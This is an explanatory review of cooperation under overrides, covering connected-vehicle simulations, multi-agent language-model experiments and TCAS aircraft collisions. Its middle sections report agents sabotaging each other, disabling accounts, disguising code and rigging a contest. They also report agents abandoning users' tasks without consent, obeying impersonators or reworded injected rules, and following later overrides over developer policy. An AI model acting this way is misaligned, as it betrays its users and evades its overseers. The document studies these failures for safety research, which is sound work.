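When cars need radio contact to cooperate, the benefit can disappear abruptly, because any given pair either has a link or doesn't. In *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety*, Zhao, Molnar and Yu (2024) simulated two cooperating cars with human-driven cars between them, and treated ten cars in between as roughly the most that radio range allows. If 5% of cars cooperate, a cooperating car has a partner ahead within that range about 43% of the time. If 30% of the cooperating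 cars are overridden, this falls to 32%.

### Crossings where only some cars take part

Junctions make the dependence on partners easier to see. Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, simulated a roadside computer that changes the order in which cars cross. Their 316 scenarios covered 13 real locations, including intersections, roundabouts and a narrowed road. Five times a second, the computer does the following:

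1. It lists possible changes of priority between pairs of cooperating cars.
2. It predicts the next 12 seconds under each option. It assumes that every human driver will take whichever route conflicts most with the others.
3. It picks the option that loses the least time, with a small penalty for changing the previous plan.
4. It gives each yielding car an earliest time to enter the shared zone, and each priority car a latest time to leave it.

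With 40% of cars cooperating, average waiting time was 13% lower and throughput 3% higher than in the same traffic without planning. With all cars cooperating, waiting time was 65% lower and throughput 19% higher.

The planner can reorder two cars only if both cooperate. When 40% of cars cooperate, about 16% of pairs can be reordered, and the gains at that share were about 16 to 20% of those at full participation. If owners then overrode 30% of the cooperating cars, 28% of all cars would still cooperate, and about 8% of pairs could be reordered. By this rough rule, the 13% cut in waiting would shrink to about 6%.

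About half of the benefit at 40% came from telling cooperating cars which others would not cross their path. This alone cut waiting by 7% without requiring any car to give way, because the cooperating cars stopped yielding unnecessarily. A protocol that shares this kind of information loses less when a principal overrides an agent than one that depends on negotiating who goes first, though false information about a route would be dangerous.

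In this design, if any car rejects its part of a plan, the computer cancels the manoeuvre for everyone and starts again. In the simulations, each car's own software decided whether to reject its part. If each owner could also refuse, and did so 5% of the time, a plan involving four cars would fail about 19% of the time and one involving ten about 40%. Cancelling is the safe response to a refusal that comes before any car has moved, but it makes larger plans more likely to fail.

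### Cars that learned to expect courtesy

Cooperating cars also have to cope with drivers who behave differently from those their designers had in mind. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, trained four automated cars among 18 simulated human drivers to help a human-driven car join or leave a motorway. Each automated car maximised

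cos φ × its own reward + sin φ × the reward of others

The car is purely selfish at an angle φ of 0° and purely altruistic at 90°. An angle in between gave the best results.

The researchers then varied how aggressively the human drivers behaved. Cautious drivers kept a time gap of 3 seconds and avoided making others brake at more than 2 m/s². Aggressive drivers kept a gap of half a second and would make others brake at up to 12 m/s². Cars trained among cautious drivers did worst when they met aggressive drivers. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on people to make room, so they never learned to create a safe gap themselves. Training among moderate drivers or a mixture of styles worked much better.

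The lesson probably extends to overrides, since an agent trained only with partners that keep their promises may learn to depend on those promises. Including broken promises in training would be a natural remedy, although Valiente and colleagues did not test it. Their simulated drivers were not trained on human data, so the ranking of training conditions is more useful than any crash rate.

Cooperation brought its largest gains over selfish driving when the human drivers were aggressive. The presence of many defectors is therefore no reason for the other cars to stop cooperating, as long as their safety doesn't depend on cooperation.

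### Filters that step in before a crash

Another approach leaves the cooperative controller as it is and adds a safety filter, which changes a command only when the command would use up too much of the gap. The filter tracks a margin

h = s − T·v

where s is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and T is a minimum time gap. It allows h to shrink only at a limited rate, which falls towards zero as h does. Zhao, Molnar and Yu set that rate at 5h per second. A car with 1 m of margin can then lose it at up to 5 m/s, but one with 0.1 m left can lose it at only 0.5 m/s.

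In *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances*, Zhao and Yu (2023) tested a filter that accounts for late information and slow brakes. One automated car drove behind a human-driven car and ahead of four others, all at 20 m/s. Its commands took effect after 0.4 s, and in one version it also received data from the last car 0.8 s late.

When the lead car braked at 5 m/s² for 3.5 seconds, the wave-damping controller braked gently, as designed, and the automated car hit the lead car. With the filter, the automated car braked harder and stayed clear. A filter that ignored the delay failed. Allowing for the delay requires an extra margin of ½·a·τ², where a is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead and τ is the delay. At 5 m/s² and 0.4 s, the margin is only 0.4 m.

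In another test, the last car suddenly accelerated towards the one in front of it, like the owner in the merging example. The filter made the automated car speed up, and the human drivers behind it followed, which made room. The filter treats the automated car's own gap as a strict limit, but when it can't satisfy every limit, it may relax those for the cars behind, at a penalty.

The guarantee assumes known bounds on how hard the lead car can brake and accelerate. Those are physical limits, so that assumption is safer than the one behind Kennedy and colleagues' platoon controller, which relied on a human driver to obey the speed limit.

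Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation made traffic smoother but left the cooperating cars less safe unless they had safety filters. When the lead car braked to a stop, the last cooperating car experienced 59% of the lead car's speed disturbance without a filter and 70% with one, so the filter gave up some smoothness. The filter protected both cooperating cars even when the researchers used the wrong model of human driving, but protecting the human-driven cars between them required an extra margin for errors in that model. The safety guarantee can also fail if a car would have to brake harder than it can.

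The simulations measured safety in different ways, so their results can't be ranked against one another:

| Simulation | Share cooperating | Compared with | Safety measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiente and colleagues | 4 of 22 vehicles | Selfish automated cars | Runs with a crash | Cooperation helped most among aggressive drivers |
| Zhao and Yu | 1 of 6 | Same controller, no filter | Rear-end collision | Collision without the filter, none with it |
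| Zhao and colleagues | From 2 of 3 to 2 of 12 | Same controller, no filter | Time gap of at least 0.8 s | Both cooperating cars kept the gap at every share |
| Mertens and Buchholz | 40% | No planning | Cars using the same zone less than 1 s apart | Fell from 0.2% to 0.1% |
| Mertens and Buchholz | 100% | No planning | Cars using the same zone less than 1 s apart | Fell from 0.3% to 0.0% |

### The price of always yielding

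If a car always gives way to avoid a collision, other road users can take advantage of it. In 2018 the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed this as a game of chicken between pedestrians and cautious self-driving cars. Each side gains by going first, but both lose badly if neither gives way.

Some illustrative numbers show why caution changes the game. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once and loses 1,000 if a car hits them. If the chance that the driver fails to stop is p, stepping out pays only when

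(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

which means that p must be below about 0.1%. Even a small doubt about human drivers keeps most people on the kerb. If everyone knows that a car always stops, p is zero and stepping out always pays.

The delay to the car can grow very quickly. If people step out independently at an average rate of λ per second, and the car needs T seconds with nobody in its way, its average wait is

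(e^(λT) − 1)/λ − T

| People stepping out | Average wait, 5 s needed | Average wait, 4 s needed |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 s | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |
| One every 5 s | 3.6 s | 2.1 s |
| One every 2 s | 17 s | 9 s |
| One every second | 142 s | 50 s |

Real pedestrians often cross in groups, which shortens the wait. But as more people learn that the car will stop, more of them step out, and the car's wait becomes more like those in the lower rows of the table. The last column also shows why a robotaxi operator would be tempted to make its cars more assertive. On a busy street, accepting a gap one second shorter cuts the wait by half or more, but it leaves the car less time to react to someone who stumbles or changes their mind.

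Drivers can also exploit caution. Valiente and colleagues warn that overly conservative automated cars are vulnerable to aggressive drivers, particularly at intersections, and can cause congestion and even safety hazards. A wave-damping car is similarly exposed because it leaves a gap ahead that a driver in the next lane may cut into. Drivers on the circular track could not do this. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers are less likely to overtake a car whose controller also considers the vehicles behind it, but its analysis covers a single lane and leaves overtaking to future work.

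In Zhong and colleagues' model, the prospect of arriving late adds to a driver's distrust, so being exploited may lead to overrides. Each override leaves fewer cooperating cars to share the burden.

A planner can limit some burdens of yielding without threatening anyone. In Mertens and Buchholz's planner, a car's lost time counts for more the longer it has been waiting, and counts double after ten seconds, so no cooperating car has to wait forever to keep the others moving. The rule can't bind drivers outside the scheme, whose obligations depend on right-of-way law.

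### When a cooperator stops halfway

Most of these studies model people who never cooperated. These people may behave rudely or erratically, but no other vehicle has moved into a dangerous position because of a promise they made. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when fewer people cooperate than of what happens when a cooperator defects.

Safety filters come closest to covering that moment, because they respond to speeds and gaps whatever the cause. But the versions Zhao and his co-authors tested work only within one lane. Both teams leave sideways movement to future work, so their guarantees don't cover a merging car that is already halfway across the lane marking.

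Rejoining may also be harder after repeated overrides than it is in these simulations. Mu and colleagues' automated cars took an average of 4.5 seconds to identify a nearby connected vehicle, then stayed in cooperative mode for over 99% of a 20-minute run. If owners kept taking over and handing back control, the cars behind might have to search again each time. At 25 m/s, a car would travel about 112 m during each search.

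The crossing planner has a more dangerous gap because it allows one second for communication and processing, and assumes that cars follow the old plan during that second. Suppose an owner has agreed to wait but accelerates into the junction just as the priority car arrives. At 50 km/h, the priority car travels another 14 m before a new plan takes effect, and only its own sensors and brakes can prevent a crash. Mertens and Buchholz could measure that risk by rerunning their 316 scenarios with a few drivers who accept a place in the queue and then enter before their turn.

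## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The cars in those simulations exchange only a few fixed kinds of message. Language-model agents can also argue with a defector, warn one another and agree on new rules, so a group of them might cope better when a principal overrides one member. Researchers have studied such groups in shared-resource games, programming teams and a live deployment.

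Very few of these experiments include an override. Most include errors, conflicting orders from different principals, or prompted defection, where researchers instruct one agent to work against the group.

| Situation | Does the agent's principal want what it does? | Had the agent already committed itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes | Usually |
| Prompted defection | Yes, with the researchers in the principal's role | Rarely |
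| Error | No | Often, and it is still trying to deliver |
| Conflicting orders | Yes | Rarely |

Prompted defection models the damage an override can do well, because a capable agent is following instructions to work against the group, but it models the surprise of an override poorly, because the agent usually has those instructions from the start. Errors resemble overrides least, because the principal of a faulty agent would welcome a correction, whereas a principal who has just overridden an agent may well do it again. Conflicting orders reproduce the dispute between principals, but usually in experiments with no protocol that an override would break.

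### One defector among four

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a stock of fish. In each round, four agents talk and then decide how much to take. The game lasts 12 rounds unless the stock runs out first.

In some games, the researchers made one agent defect in one of six ways, such as taking as much as possible or making false promises. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted five plans for the defector and chose the one that scored best for payoff, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and fit with the intended behaviour. It then revised the plan after every round. Human raters found the intended behaviour in 29 of the 30 games they checked.

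The table gives the average number of rounds the stock lasted, with the share of games that reached round 12 in brackets. The last column is the average over all six ways of defecting.

| Model | All four cooperate | One defects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 6.0 (20%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 (100%) | 5.2 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 (80%) | 3.5 (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 (20%) | 2.0 (0%) |
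| Mistral Large | 6.7 (33%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues' main finding is that a single defector could make a group collapse within 1 to 7 rounds, while cooperative groups lasted all 12 if they ran one of the two GPT models. Groups running Mistral 7B emptied the stock in the first round whether or not anyone defected, so overrides would not be their main problem.

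The type of defection also mattered. With GPT-4.1-mini in the fishing game, the stock ran out fastest when the defector was openly greedy or moved early to claim a large share. It lasted longer when the defector made threats or engaged in panic buying, and longer still when the defector made false promises.

The group lasted longest when the defector took extra fish only to punish others for overfishing. But in one such plan, the agent warned that it would take 40 units in every later round if anyone took more than 8 in a round. Agents in the cooperative GPT groups took an average of 10 units per round without running down the stock, so this punisher would have destroyed the fishery in response to a catch that did no harm.

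These defectors were also unusually skilful. When the defector was given a single plan that was not checked, scored or revised, the group kept about 51% of its normal health, a combined measure of survival, catch, equality and restraint. With the full planning process, the group kept about 16%. An owner who simply tells an agent to take more fish would probably do less damage than the table shows.

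### What the other three could do

The compliant agents could talk to the defector and choose their own catches, but they could not expel it, fine it or limit its catch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested no countermeasures.

In principle, restraint alone can save a fishery like this if it comes early enough. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 units and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to that limit. Four agents taking 10 each leave 60, and the lake refills. Now one agent starts taking 25:

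| Round | Stock at the start | Stock left if the other three still take 10 each | Most each of the three could take without the stock shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45, which grows to 90 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 90 | 35, which grows to 70 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 15, which grows to 30 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 30 | None | It shrinks even if they take nothing |

In the first round, each compliant agent needs to give up less than 2 units, but by the fourth, no amount is enough. The defector also benefits from the other agents' restraint, as in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment with compensating agents. Here, it ends up with three times as much as any other agent.

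In some other games, players can act against the defector directly. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard of six trees. Apples grew back, but a tree disappeared once somebody took its last apple. A bot over-harvested throughout, and the researchers removed apples at random up to three times per game. Players could attack, and some groups could talk.

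The human groups coped well with the disruptions whether or not they could talk. GPT-4 groups that couldn't talk did much worse as the disruptions became more severe. Talking helped them considerably, but not enough to match the human groups. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the agents tended to take it. In a longer game with slower regrowth, human groups kept about 60% of the trees. GPT-4 wasn't tested in that version because its groups had been using up all the apples in the shorter game.

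When players could talk, they shared the harvest slightly less equally. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that the players were keeping the bot away from the trees, but didn't measure this directly. If so, the useful ability was blocking the defector, which talking helped the players coordinate. GPT-4 is now several generations old and played from written descriptions of the scene, so the gap between people and agents may have narrowed since.

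Newer agents don't necessarily use the power to exclude someone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a fishery wrote laws as computer code, tested them and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the chance that the community survived with nobody starving rose from 52.5% to 75% with self-government. When there wasn't enough for everyone, the agents readily drafted laws to remove members but often rejected these laws in the vote, and the fishery collapsed.

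How the exile law was presented strongly affected the vote. The same law passed 8% of the time when a preview named its victim immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. These agents were choosing whom to sacrifice in a famine, which is harder to justify than expelling a rule-breaker, but the result still supports agreeing on exclusion rules before anyone defects.

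Small models can also punish the wrong members. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to penalize others. This option raises cooperation among people, but it didn't among the agents. At three model sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Agents that had just been punished were about as likely as others to punish next.

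Penalties also require evidence of a violation. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reports a simulation in which inspecting 10% of members' reports roughly doubled the group's accuracy, from 27% to 54%. When inspectors could not tell false reports from true ones, penalties of any size had no benefit. Han also tested Llama and Mistral models for strategic lying but found no false reports in 2,400 decisions, so the benefit of inspection was shown only in simulation.

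### Faulty members and agents that check them

When the problem is a mistake, the other agents may be able to repair it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first posted in 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. In some runs, they rewrote the agent's role description to instruct it to introduce subtle errors. In others, they altered an agent's messages before the other agents received them. The other agents were not told that anything was wrong.

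The systems had three kinds of structure, and performance fell by different amounts:

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, which also talk among themselves | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical structure under the two methods of introducing errors. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Code generation had the largest drop, at 22.6%, while translation dropped only 4.7%.

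The faulty agent's role mattered too. In a simulated software company, the team's coding score was 26.8 out of 100 when the programmer was faulty and 22.0 when the product manager was. Overriding an agent that assigns work could therefore do more harm than overriding one that only carries it out.

The researchers then tried two repairs. The first, called the Challenger, is an addition to every agent's role description that tells it to question the work it receives. The second is the Inspector, an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects any errors. These are the coding scores of a linear team consisting of an analyst, a coder and a tester:

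| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder with altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that the repairs recovered up to 96.4% of errors, but that figure is the share of lost performance they recovered. Rewriting the coder's role lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two repairs together restored 31.7 of them. This is the best result from one small team on one type of task.

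False reassurance could defeat the checking. Agents that had spotted a bug let it through when a comment in the code said that it had been corrected. An overridden car that keeps broadcasting "under way" misleads the receiver in the same way, because the receiver trusts the broadcast instead of checking what the car is doing.

An Inspector would also be hard to introduce among independent principals, since each would have to let it read and rewrite their agent's messages. It works only when there is time for a check. A team can repair code before anyone runs it, but if a car closes a promised gap, the merging car may already be in danger when an inspector notices.

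### What newer models have changed

More capable models are better at both sabotage and repair. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) repeated the linear experiment with newer open models of different sizes. They told the programmer agent to insert subtle bugs and compared the team's score with an honest team's. In the original design, a tester reported on the code, but no agent could act on the report. The researchers added a final agent, the Fixer, that could change the code.

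| Model | Points lost without the Fixer | Points lost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.8 | 2.4 |

The smallest model lost no performance because it was too weak to carry out the sabotage. The largest Qwen model followed the order very well, and another copy of the same model then undid almost all the damage. McAllister and colleagues conclude that the linear teams in the earlier study were probably fragile because no agent could correct mistakes, not because they were linear.

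This is encouraging for shared code repositories, where a reviewer can examine a change before it takes effect. But the tasks were short puzzles with a clear right answer, and the saboteur never adapted to the reviewer. If a reviewer rejects an owner's change, the owner can disguise it better and try again, or can override the reviewer if they own that agent too.

The ranking of team structures also changed in newer work, where the one that had coped best with a faulty member was among the worst when messages were disrupted. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, delayed, removed or damaged messages between agents in nearly 16,000 test runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

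Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came when one agent passed its evidence to the agent that makes the final decision. If that evidence didn't arrive, a flat team often had another way to get it. Changing to a flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of failed tasks, while changing the model fixed less than 5%.

Switching off an agent's cooperation feature causes the same kind of silence, so a compliant agent needs a second source for anything important. It may also need to detect missing information, because when messages arrived with some of their content missing, 76% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning.

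Adding agents helps with some tasks and hinders others. In *ResMAS* (2026), larger groups with more links between members withstood random failures better. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, larger groups agreed less often. This may be because a group can solve a problem if one member finds the answer, whereas agreement needs everyone. In most failures to agree, the group stalled rather than settling on a wrong value. A stall only delays a group of coding agents, but vehicles keep moving while they negotiate, so they need a fallback mode.

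### Deciding whom to believe

An overridden agent may send false reports, and the other agents then have to work out which one to distrust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this ability. An agent used reports from four scouts to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route. It was not told that a scout might lie, but one did so at a fixed rate. Because the scouts' reports overlapped, the lying scout's claims eventually contradicted the others'.

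Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew pointed to the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly.

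Making agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but would make them even less likely to listen to a single member who has new information. That matters after an override because the first agent to notice a broken promise may be the only one with evidence of it.

Agents can avoid this trade-off when they can check the evidence. In one of Han's experiments, some members sent invalid reports about clues they had seen. Groups that checked each report against the original clue always found the right answer, while groups that used the same number of model calls to reason about the unchecked reports never did. Agents can check a repository's records this way, but they can't check whether a car will make the move it has announced.

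### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which agents came into conflict by following their instructions. It told three copies of the same model to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each model was tested in 120 episodes of up to four hours each.

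The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to take part.
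- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. The 98% overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its episodes, and some with the related Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then restored the others' access before they all agreed to stop. This can work in a repository, where an agent can give back what it took, but two vehicles that use force first may not get the chance to negotiate.

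In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests.

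The losing agents' users hadn't agreed to the contest. The agents behaved well toward the group by keeping their agreement, but to a losing user, the agent dropped its task because of a deal with strangers. A user who discovers this has an obvious reason to override the agent, which would break the truce. Agents that ask their users before settling take longer, but their agreement is more likely to last.

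The agents had no protocol, so the conflict arose without anyone breaking a promise. It is relevant to overrides mainly because the agents so readily mistook a conflicting instruction for hostility. A compliant agent could easily make the same mistake about an owner who overrides an agent for safety reasons.

All three agents in each episode were also copies of the same model, which may have made a truce easier to reach. But similarity can be dangerous. In another Anthropic experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which is further evidence against assuming that members of a group fail independently.

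### When conflicting orders reach one agent

A single agent may also receive conflicting instructions, such as a protocol rule from its developer and a later order from its owner to break that rule. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on 1,080 such conflicts, changing only how the instructions reached the model.

The order of the instructions often determined which one a model followed. When two conflicting lines appeared in one message, models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, but this fell to between 23% and 63% when the lines came in separate messages. When a policy was in the opening system message, where developers usually put their rules, every Qwen model followed the later line in most conflicts. The gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts on which they acted.

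A protocol rule that exists only as text in a prompt is therefore weak protection against an override. Some agents in an ecosystem might follow the rule while others running different models do not, and the other agents would not know which ones follow it.

Agents that serve several people at once have related problems. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that even leading models followed instructions much less reliably when users' wishes conflicted, and protected private information less well as conversations went on.

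Better obedience to the right person would solve only part of this. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 conversations that tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while another party presses it for information or concessions. People need that loyalty from an agent that negotiates for them. But a loyal agent may also break its promise to the other party as soon as its principal tells it to, so a group also needs to know how its members treat people and agents other than their principals.

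### Owners and strangers in a live deployment

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues spent two weeks testing agents outside such tidy scenarios (*Agents of Chaos*). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer. They talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

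The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who set it up and can change its permissions, from non-owners, who can talk to it but have no authority over it. The agents still carried out most requests from non-owners that weren't obviously harmful, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

A stranger gained even more control by pretending to be the owner. When the stranger changed their display name to match the owner's, the agent noticed that the underlying account was different. But when the same person opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the false name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. An outside observer would find it hard to tell an attack like this from a genuine override, because in both cases the agent is obeying someone it believes is its owner.

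In another case, a non-owner persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document and later added special days with their own rules. Ash refused to follow these rules about half the time, but the non-owner reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down and passed them the link unprompted. A shared protocol that one party can rewrite unnoticed gives that party a way to override every agent that follows it.

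Some defences worked. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they confirmed their suspicion by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account.

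The researchers set out to find weaknesses, so their cases give no failure rates. They also used OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, with several users at once, against its makers' advice. Many of the failures needed only one agent and one stranger. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warns against attributing every failure in a group to interaction between its members.

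In one case, an owner did override an agent's commitment. The agent, Ash, had named a researcher, Alex, in a public post without permission. Alex complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate and demanded more, until Ash promised to leave the server. Ash repeated this promise for over an hour. Then its owner, Chris, told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately replied that it would stay.

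Under the rule Wei and colleagues propose, owning Ash did not in itself entitle Chris to cancel Ash's promise to Alex. Yet Chris had good reason to step in. Alex had obtained the promise through pressure, as a deliberate test, and Ash couldn't have carried it out anyway, because only an administrator could remove it from the server. An agent that held to every promise would have been easier to exploit here. It would have been safer for Ash to check with Chris before promising to leave, when changing course would have harmed no one.

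## Aircraft collision avoidance when one pilot disobeys

Nobody was hurt when Ash went back on its promise to leave the server, but the stakes are much higher in a protocol that airliners have relied on for more than thirty years. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that detects a possible collision and advises pilots to climb or descend. It does not normally move the controls, so the pilots, who are its human principals, can override it at any moment by doing something else. Flight recorders and official investigations show, second by second, what happens to a crew that complies when the other crew does not.

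### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The basic procedure, as described by Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, works like this:

1. Each TCAS unit sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply itself contains the altitude.
2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left.
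3. Above 20,000 ft, it typically warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds ahead. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also too close in altitude, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".
4. The two units exchange messages so that one crew receives advice to climb and the other to descend.
5. The pilots should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute. If that won't be enough, TCAS can raise it to 2,500.

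Every aircraft has a fixed transponder address. If both units would choose the same direction, the unit with the lower address has priority.

Designers assume that a pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then takes about 3 seconds to climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute. At that rate, each aircraft moves about 700 ft in 35 seconds, including the reaction time. Two aircraft that start at the same altitude end up 1,400 ft apart if both crews comply, but only 700 ft apart if one complies and the other stays level. If one crew complies and the other does the opposite of its advice, both aircraft move the same way and the separation may be zero.

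### The near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft converged near 37,000 ft. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing, while Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250, was cruising. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that a trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number.

The 747's captain had just begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The captain kept descending. He told investigators that the engines were already at idle, so climbing risked a stall, and that he had believed the controller understood the whole traffic situation. The DC-10's crew followed the TCAS advice, so both aircraft descended for almost half a minute.

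In the last few seconds, the 747's captain pushed the nose down hard. The DC-10's crew had followed the protocol for half a minute, but they now pulled their nose up although TCAS was still advising a faster descent. Their departure from the protocol helped to avoid a collision. The 747's captain estimated the vertical gap at about 10 m. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously.

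The controllers didn't know that TCAS had advised either crew. They twice told the DC-10 to turn and got no answer, then told Flight 957, which did not exist, to descend. The DC-10's crew reported its TCAS descent only after the aircraft had passed each other, as the airline's manuals allowed. The Commission notes that both crews were on the same radio frequency, so an earlier report might have alerted the 747's crew. A compliant agent can therefore help by announcing its actions, even to parties outside the protocol.

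### The collision over Überlingen

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane carrying two were both at 36,000 ft over southern Germany. The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that the air traffic service had for years tolerated only one controller working during quiet periods at night. The controller on duty noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

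The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction, and the crew acknowledged it.

The Tupolev's TCAS computer recorded both aircraft. It rounded altitudes down to steps of 128 ft, so altitudes recorded one step apart can actually differ by only a few feet. Negative speeds are descents.

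| Time | Distance, nautical miles | Boeing: altitude, ft (ft/min) | Tupolev: altitude, ft (ft/min) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | 35,968 (0) | 35,968 (−101) | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | 35,968 (0) | 35,968 (−155) | Boeing: "descend"; Tupolev: "climb" |
| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | 35,840 (−1,462) | 35,712 (−1,871) | Boeing: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:16 | 3.1 | 35,584 (−2,047) | 35,456 (−2,227) | Both still descending |
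| 21:35:23 | 1.8 | 35,328 (−2,535) | 35,200 (−2,152) | Tupolev: "increase climb", a second later |
| 21:35:31 | 0.2 | 34,944 (−2,392) | 34,944 (−1,841) | Collision, a second later |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, and all 71 people aboard died. The Boeing's crew had told the controller about its TCAS descent at 21:35:19, which was 23 seconds after the TCAS advice and 13 seconds before the collision.

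Ladkin argues that the Boeing crew's compliance with the advice to descend was a necessary cause of the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed underneath, by about 600 ft on Ladkin's figures or about 1,100 ft based on the BFU's collision altitude. This doesn't mean the crew was wrong to comply, but the advice was safe only if the Tupolev didn't descend too, and the crew kept receiving it long after the Tupolev had started descending.

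### Why version 7.0 did not reverse its advice

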